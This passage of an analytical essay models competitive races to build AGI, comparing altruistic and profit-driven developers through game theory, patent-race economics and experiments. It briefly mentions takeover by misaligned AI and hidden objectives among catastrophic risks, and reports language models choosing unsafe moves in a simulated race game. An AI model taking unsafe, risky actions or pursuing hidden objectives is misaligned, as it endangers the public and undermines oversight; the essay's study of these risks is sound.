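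The formula probably overstates the value of deploying. It assigns waiting a value of 0 when the rival holds back, as if nobody would ever build the system, but a developer that waits could deploy later with more precautions.

### Two developers with opposite beliefs

The rival is making the same calculation. Suppose Developer 1 gives its own method a 90% chance of working and Developer 2's an 80% chance, while Developer 2 believes the reverse. The prize is worth 10 and a catastrophe −1,000. Each developer values deploying at 9 − 100, or −91, so both wait if each is sure that the other will hold back. But if each is sure that the other will deploy, waiting is worth −200, because of the 20% chance of catastrophe, and both rush.

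The developers switch from waiting to rushing when r passes about 0.46. Developer 1 may expect Developer 2 to rush only because Developer 2 expects Developer 1 to rush. Both predictions are then correct, even though neither developer would have rushed without expecting the other to.

Suppose two developers' methods each have an 80% chance of working, but each developer believes its own has a 90% chance. Each therefore believes that by winning it would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The real risk is 20% whoever wins, and both have given up the chance to wait.

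Mutual restraint is still possible when developers distrust each other's methods, but it is more fragile. If r is 0, π′ disappears from the formula, because a system that nobody deploys can't fail. The stag-hunt essay discussed in the first section similarly finds that how bad it would be to lose has no effect on whether mutual restraint is stable. But if each developer gives the other's method only a 40% chance of working instead of 80%, a suspicion of about 15% that the other will deploy is enough to make both rush, so a promise to wait would have to be very credible.

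### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

Most critics of racing dispute the claim that a rival will deploy if the developer waits. Abraham and colleagues do so with the RAND game described earlier, in which mutual restraint is stable if haste is dangerous enough. Their model largely agrees with Tan's, despite seeming to contradict it. If the other side accelerates, both sides face the danger whatever the developer does, so the danger doesn't affect the developer's choice, as in Tan's model. The danger counts fully against accelerating when the other side holds back, because it then arises only if the developer accelerates.

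The RAND game therefore also has a tipping point. With the earlier numbers and a danger of 4, accelerating brings an expected gain of 2 and an expected added danger of 4 × (1 − r), where r is the chance that the other side accelerates. Accelerating pays only if r is above one half. (This calculation is original, as Abraham and colleagues don't assign a probability to the rival's choice.)

Tan replies that the RAND game describes the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, the rival accelerates by default and can no longer be deterred. That may be true of some races, but it is an assumption about r that Tan's model doesn't prove.

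Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and each side earns interim returns until then. Restraint can fail in this version even if AGI is too dangerous to rush, because accelerating earns more in the meantime. Suppose the danger is again 4, so that a side that accelerates alone ends up 2 worse off in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, extra earnings of about 0.22 a round are enough to make accelerating worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, the extra earnings must be 2. When both sides recognise a large danger, restraint therefore gets easier as AGI gets closer. With a danger of only 1, restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, because the prize is then worth more than the danger.

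In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that r depends partly on what the developer does. By racing, a developer can convince its rivals that they must race too, or that a mutual slowdown is impossible. Their argument is mainly about states. In 2025 they wrote that a true AGI race had not yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries and leading labs.

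They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone scores 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the added risks, and racing alone to 3 because winning may not bring dominance. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. But if the rival races, holding back still scores 0 and racing scores 1. They don't say what a developer should do if its rival will race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic.

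A defender of racing can reply that there are many rivals. If each of four has an independent 20% chance of deploying while the developer waits, the chance that at least one does is 59%. With the success chances of 90% and 80% used above, that is enough for a developer who fears catastrophe to favour speed, even though no single rival is likely to deploy. Persuading one competitor to wait might not change the decision. But rivals' choices are probably not independent, since they all have less reason to hurry if the leader visibly slows down.

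Waiting also doesn't always mean losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing, which makes their AI fully safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, a state with a large enough lead can pause and still probably win. If losing control of AI would be bad enough, pausing is each state's best choice.

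At lower costs, the outcome depends on how close the states are and how much they gain by winning. In what Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", each state will pause if it expects the other to. In "Subversion", the leader pauses but the state behind races to overtake it. In "Preemption", which is most likely when they are nearly level, both race. A defender of the argument could accept all this and say that the leading developers are nearly level. The model also gives every state that races the same 15% risk, so it can't represent a developer that hurries because it thinks its rival's method is worse.

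### How safe the rival would be by then

Critics have paid less attention to the claim that the rival's method is less safe. Abraham and colleagues assume that both sides see the risks alike, and Roussel and colleagues assume that both sides' methods are equally risky. But Tan notes that players who invest different amounts in safety research would end up with different chances of success, so the belief that a rival is less safe may be justified.

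Even so, the relevant question is how safe the rival's system would be when the rival deployed it, which might be much later. Tan assumes that the chance of success rises with the time spent on safety research, as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the research time and λ is the speed of learning. But Tan uses the same τ when comparing going first with coming second, as if the rival would deploy at the moment the player declined to.

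The cost of a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between going first and coming second only if waiting adds no safety. If both developers have a 90% chance of success today, and one waits long enough for the rival to do a tenth more safety research, Tan's formula puts the rival's chance at about 92%. In the earlier case, with a prize of 50, a deployment cost of 9 and a catastrophe costing 900, going first is still better, at −54 compared with about −71 for coming second. But if the catastrophe costs 9,000, going first is worth −864 and coming second about −715, so the developer should wait even though the rival is certain to deploy. (These calculations are original.)

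The race may also cause some of the difference in safety that a developer uses to justify racing. If a rival skips tests because it fears being overtaken, its current practice shows how safe it is under pressure. The developer applying that pressure shouldn't assume the rival would be equally careless without it.

### Whether going first stops the rival

Going first helps only if the developer's system can prevent the deployment of the rival's system or contain its failure. The formula above assumes that a safe system always can. To drop that assumption, let k be the chance that the developer's safe system does so. Suppose also that the rival is certain to deploy otherwise, and that the two success chances are again 90% and 80%.

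If the developer waits, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If it goes first, its own system fails 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, the rival's system still causes a catastrophe with probability 0.2 × (1 − k), where k is the chance that the developer's system can stop the rival's. If k is 0, the total risk is 28%, which is worse than waiting. Going first reduces the risk only if k is above about 0.44, even though the rival is certain to build its system and the developer's is safer.

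Those who think k is high usually expect the first AGI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt this. A slight lead may not be enough, since the advantage could require a system many generations more capable than the rival's. Rivals could also steal the model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage the project. AI systems might speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes a large one, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system.

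One can defend going first without relying on domination. A safe and capable system might find the flaws in a rival's system before its release, produce safety research that the rival adopts, or help build defences against an attack. These would all raise k without giving the developer power over anyone. But some depend on the rival's cooperation, and a rival that has just lost a race may be reluctant to cooperate. A developer could also offer many of these benefits without deploying first.

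In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) adds to the chess comparison described in the first section by imagining several cities, each racing to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or hostile soldiers, and seeing other cities pull theirs in is no evidence that yours contains treasure. Grace objects when people use their rivals' haste to justify imposing large risks on everyone else, and when they give up on coordination because they assume those rivals cannot be dissuaded.

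An altruistic developer can reply that AI differs from the original story, where a city that pulled in a bad horse doomed only itself and the other cities could stay safe by leaving theirs outside. In the AI case, the soldiers would attack every city. A city that can search its horse better than its neighbours can search theirs may therefore have a reason to go first, but only if what is inside its horse can deal with the soldiers in the others. Otherwise, pulling it in just adds another chance of an attack.

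### What haste costs

A developer may be confident in its method because of how the method works when developed without haste. If the developer has to rush to arrive first, π should be the chance that the rushed version works. Suppose haste lowers the developer's chance of success from 90% to 85%, while the rival's stays at 80%. Rushing then reduces the risk of catastrophe only if r is above 0.75, compared with 0.5 if haste had no effect. If haste lowers the chance to 80%, the developer is no safer than the rival, and preemption can't reduce the risk even if the rival is certain to deploy.

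*Against racing to AGI* explains how haste could use up such an advantage. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability, so they will have finished less safety work when AI reaches dangerous levels. Competition may also draw people and computing power away from safety research.

Racing also makes some safety research less useful. Tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden objectives can show that a system is unsafe, but this helps only if the developer can then stop. A developer that has decided it must deploy before its rival has largely given up that option. Its better tests may be part of why it trusts itself more, but they would no longer affect what it does.

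Some dangers of haste have little to do with whether the AI follows its developer's intentions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse of an obedient AI, a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI, a breakdown of institutions under repeated disruption, and a gradual transfer of control to AI systems. Reducing the last four depends partly on laws, treaties and public debate, which racing leaves less time for. A developer that counts only technical failures when it estimates π will overrate the benefit of going first.

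Slowing down might also delay safety research, but that is more a reason to build capable systems for study than to deploy them early. Preemption is safest for a developer with a comfortable lead, who can go first without hurrying.

### What people do in experimental races

People also reason this way outside AI. In an experiment published in 2020, the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech asked participants to choose between receiving money and saving a mouse's life. Some decided alone about one mouse, while others decided in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one member chose the money. A larger share chose the money in the groups, where each person could think the mice would probably die anyway. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that participants acted more selfishly when someone else could take the selfish option if they didn't, but only where no social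 norm condemned that option.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han had people race each other online. The 340 participants who completed the experiment played in pairs as companies developing a technology. Every round, each player chose a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them one and a half. The unsafe move also earned more immediately, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

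The player in front at the end won 100 units, or half that in a tie. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The researchers set the maximum chance of this at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs, then multiplied it by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. With a 60% maximum, for instance, a winner that had made only unsafe moves had a 60% chance of losing everything.

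The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants played unsafe about equally often under the 60% and 90% ceilings, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. Behaviour did differ under the 10% ceiling, which the researchers added later, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports more unsafe play under the higher ceilings, while the regressions point to less, though not significantly.

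Players' responses to their opponents' choices, mentioned earlier, showed a clearer pattern, though this finding came from exploratory analysis. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. This supports the critics' view that r isn't fixed, because one side's haste seems to encourage the other's. But it is only an association, since both players' choices depended on everything earlier in the race.

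The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind predicted unsafe play after both players had made safe moves, but the result was barely significant in the fullest regression (p = 0.048) and wasn't significant when the researchers left out each participant's first move (p = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

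Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, the human participants had played unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 at 22% and 33%. Most models also kept to a narrow set of patterns, while the human participants varied widely.

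It is unclear how well language models understand such a game. Pham and colleagues audited 685 test answers from another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was correct 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. When the researchers showed it the immediate consequences of each move, its unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules hadn't changed. The seven models in the main comparison may track the game better than this small one, but their choices are still weak evidence about how AI systems would act if companies let them make real safety decisions.

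In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models played unsafe. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 20% of its turns when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

Neither version of the race tests benevolent preemption. Both gave players private payoffs, and a setback destroyed only the winner's earnings. The danger was therefore not shared and couldn't cancel out as it does in Tan's model. The players also had no alignment methods to trust. A direct test would make one player's failure wipe out both players' earnings, and would give each player private evidence that its own method was more likely to work.

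## What changes when some firms race for profit

Real AI developers probably have mixed motives, so a purely altruistic race is a special case. Suppose a profit-driven firm, which gains nothing from a rival's safe success, replaces one of two altruists. This makes the race more dangerous if developers gain speed by taking less care, but it can slow the race if they gain speed by spending money. The calculations in this section are original, except where a named paper is given as the source.

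### When speed costs care

In the smooth race described earlier, each developer's chance of finishing first is its share of the total speed, and its system is safe with a probability of 1 minus its speed. Let the altruist go at speed x and the profit-driven firm at speed y. The altruist's best speed meets the same condition as before, which simplifies to

x² + 2xy = y[1 − q(1 − y)]

The profit-driven firm places no value on the altruist's success, so its condition has the same form with q set to zero and the speeds swapped:

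y² + 2xy = x

When q is 0.5, these equations give a speed of about 0.235 for the altruist and 0.304 for the profit-driven firm. The risk from haste is the average of the two speeds, weighted by each developer's chance of finishing first, or (x² + y²)/(x + y), which comes to 27%.

| Altruist's relative trust (q) | Two altruists | One of each | Two profit-driven firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
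| 0.8 | 9% | 23% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At a trust of 0.5, the remaining altruist speeds up from 0.2 to 0.235 because its new rival is faster, and so more likely to win, and also less careful. The altruist values a win by the rival at q times the rival's care, and this value drops from 0.40 to 0.35. The profit motive itself doesn't affect the altruist's speed. If the profit-driven firm kept to a speed of 0.2, the altruist would too.

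The profit-driven firm chooses a speed of 0.304, slower than the 0.333 it would choose against another profit-driven firm. It has more to lose by rushing because it wins 56% of the time against a slower opponent, and an unsafe system would earn it nothing.

The top row of the table is the most discouraging. Two altruists who fully trust each other's methods have no reason to hurry, but when a profit-driven firm replaces one of them, the risk is 19%. The remaining altruist still thinks the rival's method is as good as its own, and hurries only because the rival applies that method carelessly. The altruist's speed is 0.09, and the rival's is 0.23.

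An altruist might also join two profit-driven firms in a race instead of replacing one of them. If its relative trust is 0.5, the risk from haste rises from 33% to 36%, because the profit-driven firms respond to the extra competitor by speeding up from 0.33 to 0.39. The altruist would still want to enter, because it expects a value of 0.42 if it enters and 0.33 if it stays out, counting its own safe success as 1 and a rival's as one half. An observer who thought all three methods equally good would see only the added risk. So whether a safety-minded newcomer helps depends on whether its method is better, which is in dispute.

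### When speed costs money

Developers can also move faster without dropping any precautions by paying for more chips and researchers. Economists often describe this kind of competition as a lottery contest, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

Suppose winning rather than losing is worth V₁ to the first firm and V₂ to the second, and they spend a and b. The first firm expects V₁ × a/(a + b) − a. It should keep spending until another dollar raises its expected prize by exactly a dollar, which happens when V₁b = (a + b)². For the second firm, the condition is V₂a = (a + b)². Solving the two together gives

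total spending = V₁V₂ / (V₁ + V₂)

and each firm pays a share of the total in proportion to its prize.

A profit-driven firm's prize for winning is its profit, P. An altruist values a safe success at W if its own method achieves it and at qW if the rival's does, so its prize for winning is only the difference, (1 − q)W. If W is 100, q is 0.8 and P is 10, the altruist's prize is 20, twice the profit-driven firm's.

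| Competitors | Spending by each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two altruists | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| One of each | Altruist 4.4, profit-driven firm 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Two profit-driven firms | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |

In this example, the race slows each time a profit-seeking firm replaces an altruist. This happens whenever the firm's prize, P, is smaller than the altruist's prize, (1 − q)W, which with these numbers means whenever relative trust, q, is below 0.9. At a trust of 0.95, the altruist's prize is 5, and replacing one of two altruists raises total spending from 2.5 to 3.3.

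P could easily be much smaller than W. A firm can charge for only part of the good its AI does, while an altruist counts all of it, including benefits to people who never pay. An altruist that expects the first powerful system to shape the whole future may put W so high that even slight distrust of its rivals makes its prize larger than any company's profits.

In the smooth race, the size of the stakes did not affect a developer's best speed. If the prize is ten times as large, a developer has ten times as much to gain by finishing first, but also ten times as much to lose if haste ruins its system. Spending does depend on the stakes, because the money comes from outside the prize and a dollar costs the same however large the prize is. Multiplying every prize by ten therefore multiplies spending by ten.

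The contest model includes what developers spend but not the danger they create. A slower race probably leaves more time for safety research, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Real developers also gain speed both by spending money and by taking risks, since a firm that has bought all the chips it can afford can still go faster by skipping tests. A profit-driven firm might therefore spend less than the altruist it replaced but also take less care, and whether the world ended up safer would depend on which effect was larger.

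### The developer behind sets the pace

If developers know each other's capabilities, which one is ahead also matters. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, how careful the leader is depends on the size of its lead and on how much the trailing developer trusts its own method. A profit-driven firm in second place acts like an altruist with no trust in its own method.

When the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the developer behind it is an altruist that half trusts its own alignment method, the leader can choose a care level of up to 0.4, whether it is altruistic or profit-driven. If a profit-driven firm replaces the altruist behind an altruistic leader, the leader's maximum care falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

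An altruistic leader can choose to let itself be overtaken, which would make no sense for a profit-driven leader. Suppose it could publicly bind itself to full care before the profit-driven firm chose its own care level. That firm would then win with a care level just under 0.8. If the leader's relative trust in that firm's method is 0.5, it values this outcome at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, twice the 0.2 it expects from staying ahead. The chance that haste causes a disaster falls from 80% to about 20%.

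With this lead, stepping aside is worthwhile for any leader whose relative trust is above 0.25, but only if the leader cannot go back on its commitment. Otherwise, once the rival had settled on a care level of 0.8, the leader could lower its own slightly and win. A rival that expected this would choose a lower level.

### Public firms in patent races

Economists studied races between selfish and public-spirited competitors well before the current interest in AI. *Regulating Innovative Activity* (Delbono and Denicolò, 1991) compares a patent race between two private firms with one between a private firm and a public firm. When the winner takes everything, private firms invest too much, because part of what each spends only duplicates the other's work. With a public firm in the race, both firms invest less, so the innovation arrives later on average, but society is better off.

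*R&D competition between public and private sectors* (2006), by Ishibashi and Matsumura, belongs to the same line of work. In *Public regulation of R&D racings*, a preliminary conference draft, Bontems and Vercammen (2006) count both papers among those in which a public firm raises welfare by slowing the race. They also point out that both papers assume society benefits equally whichever firm makes the discovery. The public firm in these models therefore resembles an altruist that fully trusts its rival.

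Bontems and Vercammen drop that assumption. In their model, a private winner charges a monopoly price, while a public winner charges a competitive one. The public firm has a reason to hurry because it knows that society gains more if it wins.

Their formulas show how large this effect can be. In an illustrative example, with numbers that do not come from the draft, a private winner's profit is 1 and the cost of research is such that two private firms would each have a 40% chance of making the discovery. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is then 64%. If a public firm replaces one of them and the discovery is worth 1 to society whoever makes it, the public firm chooses a 29% chance of success, and the chance that at least one firm succeeds is 59%. If the discovery is instead worth 1.5 to society when the public firm makes it and 1.1 when the private firm does, the public firm chooses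 51%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 69%.

Only part of that eagerness comes from the public firm preferring its own win. If the discovery were worth 1.5 whoever made it, the public firm would still aim for 46%, because society gains more than any private firm could earn and there is a chance that nobody succeeds. Likewise, an altruist that fully trusts its rival might still invest heavily if it expects great benefits from AI and thinks the rival could fail to build anything.

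Patent races are a limited comparison for AI because going too fast in one wastes money but doesn't make the discovery more dangerous.

### Whether more firms make the race safer

In the smooth race, each profit-driven firm that replaces an altruist adds some risk. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) uses a model in which a single firm can cause all the damage.

Each player chooses how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the system more competitive, but beyond some level that nobody knows in advance, it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Every player deploys its system, unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so the risk depends on the system with the most freedom. A player that has given its AI less freedom than a rival has can match that rival without adding any danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning. In equilibrium, all players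 therefore give their AIs the same amount of freedom, and that amount depends only on the player keenest to win.

Polborn measures keenness by π, the value of winning as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. In one worked example, where risk rises in proportion to the freedom given to the AI, the risk with two players is

1 / [1 + 4(1 + π/2) / (απ)]

Here π is the keener player's value, and α measures how strongly the competition favours the more powerful system. With α at 3, the risk is 0.7% if both players have a π of 0.01. Raising one player's π to 0.1 increases the risk to 6.7%, and raising the other's to 0.1 as well doesn't change it. These are the lowest risks the players can sustain. It is also always an equilibrium for both players to give their systems complete freedom, because a player that tightens its limits alone only makes itself less likely to win.

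A profit-driven firm that fears for its own survival might have a lower π, and so be less eager to race, than a developer convinced that its victory would save the world. But in Polborn's model, all players develop variants of the same technology and face the same unknown danger level, so none can believe that its own method is safer.

Polborn's example of a player with a π of zero is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton first heard that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of igniting them. He later decided he could go ahead if the probability was below about three in a million.

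Polborn also finds that the risk is highest with two competitors, as long as neither they nor any additional competitors value winning more than they fear the catastrophe. With π at 0.1 and α at 3, the formula for any number of competitors gives a risk of 6.7% with two and 4.5% with five. With α at 30, the risk is 42% with two and 32% with five.

A year later, Polborn co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which reaches the opposite result. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry's total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of doom.

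The difference comes mostly from whether a losing firm's system can still do harm. Adding firms always weakens one reason to hurry, because a small increase in speed is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Among n equal firms, the gain from going slightly faster is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which falls from 0.25 with two firms to 0.16 with five. In the smooth race, however, a firm's carelessness does harm only if that firm wins, and its chance of winning falls further, from one half to one fifth. The expected harm from haste therefore shrinks faster than the gain, and each firm hurries more. In Polborn's 2025 model, a careless firm can cause the catastrophe even if it would have lost the race. The harm it expects to suffer from its own carelessness is almost as large with five firms as with two, so the smaller gain from speed makes it more cautious.

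In the money contest, when the number of altruists rises from two to five and the prize stays at 20, each developer's spending falls from 5 to 3.2, but total spending rises from 10 to 16.

The 2025 result is probably too optimistic for developers that use different alignment methods. It treats the danger as a single threshold, so a fifth system that is no freer than the other four adds no risk. But different methods can fail for different reasons. If two systems each have an independent 6.7% risk of failure, there is a 13% chance that at least one fails. With five systems at 4.5% each, that chance is 21%. Firms facing independent risks would not choose exactly these levels, but the example shows that total risk can rise even when each firm is more cautious.

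Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving it. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda's explanation is that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win. Tan's "suicide region" involves similar reasoning. The same cutoff determines whether giving each firm more resources raises or lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives. UChicago Harris reports that more resources can make the race safer when there are few competitors, because they let firms do safety work alongside capability work.

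Another result in that paper is that if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well. The same holds in the smooth race, where the profit-driven firm's best speed falls whenever its opponent's does. In the money contest, however, a promise by the altruist to spend less can backfire slightly. If the altruist cuts its spending from 4.4 to 3, the profit-driven firm raises its own from 2.2 to 2.5, because the prize is now easier to win. Total spending still falls, from 6.7 to 5.5, but the profit-driven firm becomes more likely to win.

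UChicago Harris also describes a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed as a way to make private competitors more cautious. The smooth race gives less support to this idea. If a public developer joins two profit-driven firms and holds its speed at 0.1, the firms speed up slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36. The total risk falls only from 33.3% to 32.8%, and only because the public developer sometimes wins. A public project that replaced one of the firms would reduce the risk far more.

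### Deploying early or waiting for a rival's mistakes

In the smooth race, a profit-driven firm that loses gets nothing whether or not its rival's system is safe, so it has no stake in the rival's safety. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives such a firm a commercial reason to care about its rival's safety.

Two firms each have a system that may be unsafe. Each can deploy it now, or test it for a period and then decide whether to deploy. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs the firm L in liability. If one firm deploys a safe system first and its rival follows, the first firm keeps a share k of the market, which is more than half.

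In the simplest case, tests catch every unsafe system. If immediate deployment loses money on average, the firms maximize their joint profit by both waiting. But a firm may deploy early to secure the larger market share. The value of doing so is the chance that both systems are safe, multiplied by k − ½ and by the weight the firm gives to the later period.

Suppose, for illustration, that each system has an independent 20% chance of being unsafe, L is 4.5, and the firm weighs both periods equally. On average, deploying now gains 0.8 and loses 0.9, a net loss of 0.1. The chance that both systems are safe is 64%.

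| First firm's market share (k) | Value of going first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.032 | Both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.064 | Both wait or both deploy, depending on what each expects of the other |
| 0.7 | 0.128 | Both deploy |

The firms are certain to rush when the value of going first exceeds the expected loss of 0.1. When that value is between 0.05 and 0.1, each firm deploys only if it expects the other to, because two firms that deploy together share the market and therefore the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

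The firms are also more likely to rush if their systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. When k is 0.65 and the risks are independent, going first is worth 0.096, and waiting remains an equilibrium. If the two systems are always safe or unsafe together, both are safe 80% of the time, so going first is worth 0.12 and both firms deploy.

Profit-driven firms and altruists hurry for opposite reasons. A profit-driven firm wants to deploy early because it thinks its rival's system will probably work and take its customers. An altruist hurries because it thinks the rival's alignment method will probably fail. Evidence that the rival's method is safe would therefore give the altruist less reason to hurry and the profit-driven firm more.

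Competition can also make firms wait too long. If their systems succeed or fail together and testing is unreliable, each may prefer to let the other deploy first and learn from the result, even when both would earn more by deploying immediately. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period, preventing further harm. That may be true of a faulty product, but no firm could learn from a rival's mistake if the first failure were irreversible.

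Their model also shows a difference between the two kinds of developer that doesn't depend on racing. A firm alone in the market, with no chance to test first, would deploy if the probability that its system was unsafe was below 1/(1 + L), which is 18% when L is 4.5. An altruist would also count consumers' benefits and the whole harm to society, not just the part it is liable for. If consumers gained 4 and the total harm was 90, the altruist would deploy only if that probability was below 5%. The smooth race leaves this difference out, because either kind of developer would take full care if it had no rival, so it may understate how much danger a profit-driven firm adds.

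### Whether altruists stay altruistic

So far each developer has kept the motives it started with. An altruist that has to attract investors and customers may find that difficult.

In the money contest, the altruist facing a profit-driven firm wanted to spend 4.4, which would leave the firm a 33% chance of winning. If the altruist could raise only 2, the firm would spend 2.5 and win 55% of the time. An altruist that badly wants to win therefore has a strong reason to take money from investors, who usually want a return.

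Altruism can also reduce the profit available to reinvest. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, calculate how an AI monopolist that values both profit and social welfare should set its prices. In the simplest version, a firm that gives welfare a weight of µ should set its profit margin, as a share of the price, at (1 − µ)/ε, where ε measures how sharply demand falls as the price rises.

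For an example that is not from Lehr and Restrepo's paper, suppose a unit of AI output costs 1 to produce and ε is 2. A firm that cares only about profit charges 2, while a firm with µ at one half charges 1.33. If ε is the same at every price, the second firm sells more than twice as much and earns three quarters of the profit. Lehr and Restrepo set existential risk aside, and their monopolist can give up profit because it has no rival to outspend it. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

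Investors can change how a company races without taking it over completely. Suppose a developer gives weight w to its own profit and the rest to the good of the world. It then values a rival's safe success (1 − w)q times as much as its own. If two developers fully trust each other's methods and w is 0.5, they behave like pure altruists with a relative trust of 0.5. In the smooth race, their risk from haste would be 20% instead of zero. If their relative trust were already 0.5, the same weight on profit would raise the risk from 20% to 27%.

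Economists disagree about how much competition changes ethical conduct. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), Andrei Shleifer argued that competition often causes conduct that people blame on greed, such as employing children or paying bribes. If an unethical practice lowers costs, firms that refuse to adopt it lose business to those that do. But Shleifer expected competition to encourage ethical behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people with more money are more willing to pay for ethics.

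In *The Morality of Markets*, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole find that intense competition does not generally drive out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do. Cutting corners attracts more customers in a competitive market, but each customer is worth less because profit margins are thin. They make an exception for non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers, which may have to lower their standards. Their general result is also less reassuring for an AI race in which the winner expects an enormous prize, because the gain from cutting corners would then be large.

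Experiments suggest that competition has a small average effect on moral behaviour. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) pooled 45 experimental designs for testing this effect, and a Medical Xpress article (2023) about the project describes the average effect as not large. The results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so any single experiment is a poor guide.

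In one of that article's experiments, a number-guessing game, losers became more dishonest afterwards, by about a third of a standard deviation, while winners did not change. This difference appeared only in an exploratory analysis that nobody had yet replicated. If the finding holds up, the altruist most likely to abandon its standards is the one that has fallen behind. In the known-capability race, that developer's attitude also determines how much care the leader can take.

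These experiments measured individuals over a short time, so they could not show how a company changes over several years. A company can become less altruistic even if none of its founders changes their mind. It may hire people who come for the pay, or replace managers who turned down profitable work. The industry can also become less altruistic if investors fund the least cautious firms, since the most altruistic developers would then gradually lose influence over the race.

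## Why each developer trusts its own method most

In the models described so far, altruistic developers hurry because each trusts its own alignment method more than its rivals'. This trust can arise without vanity, because each developer compares the available methods and adopts the one it thinks most likely to work. If the developers reach different conclusions, each ends up with a method it rates above the others.

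*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that choosing in this way makes even rational people overoptimistic. People who start from different beliefs overrate some options and underrate others, and they are more likely to pick one they overrate. *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002) had already used this mechanism to explain why each member of a group might think they are the best, and why two partners' estimates of their own contributions often add up to more than 100%.

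### How much distrust comes from choosing

A simple example illustrates the size of the effect. (Worked examples in this section are original unless the text names a source.) Suppose each developer rates N methods independently, with every rating between 0 and 1 equally likely, and adopts the one it rates highest. The N ratings divide the range from 0 to 1 into N + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The highest rating has N gaps below it, so a developer's average rating of its own method is N/(N + 1). The other ratings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and the highest, so they average half of it.

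| Number of methods | Average rating of own method | Average rating of a rival's different method | Relative trust (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

Relative trust averages 0.5 however many methods there are, which is low enough to create a 20% risk from haste when two developers compete in the smooth race. In this example an individual developer's q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so one developer in five trusts its rival's method less than a fifth as much as its own.

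Developers disagree more often when there are more methods to choose from. With two methods, two developers pick the same one half the time and have no reason to race. With 20, they pick the same one 5% of the time.

The figure of 0.5 depends on ratings that go down to zero. If every rating fell between 0.4 and 0.6, a developer choosing among five methods would rate its own at 0.57 and a rival's at 0.48, and q would be about 0.85. Real developers also read much of the same research, so their ratings aren't independent. The more their ratings agree, the more often they will choose the same method.

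### Why the chosen method tends to disappoint

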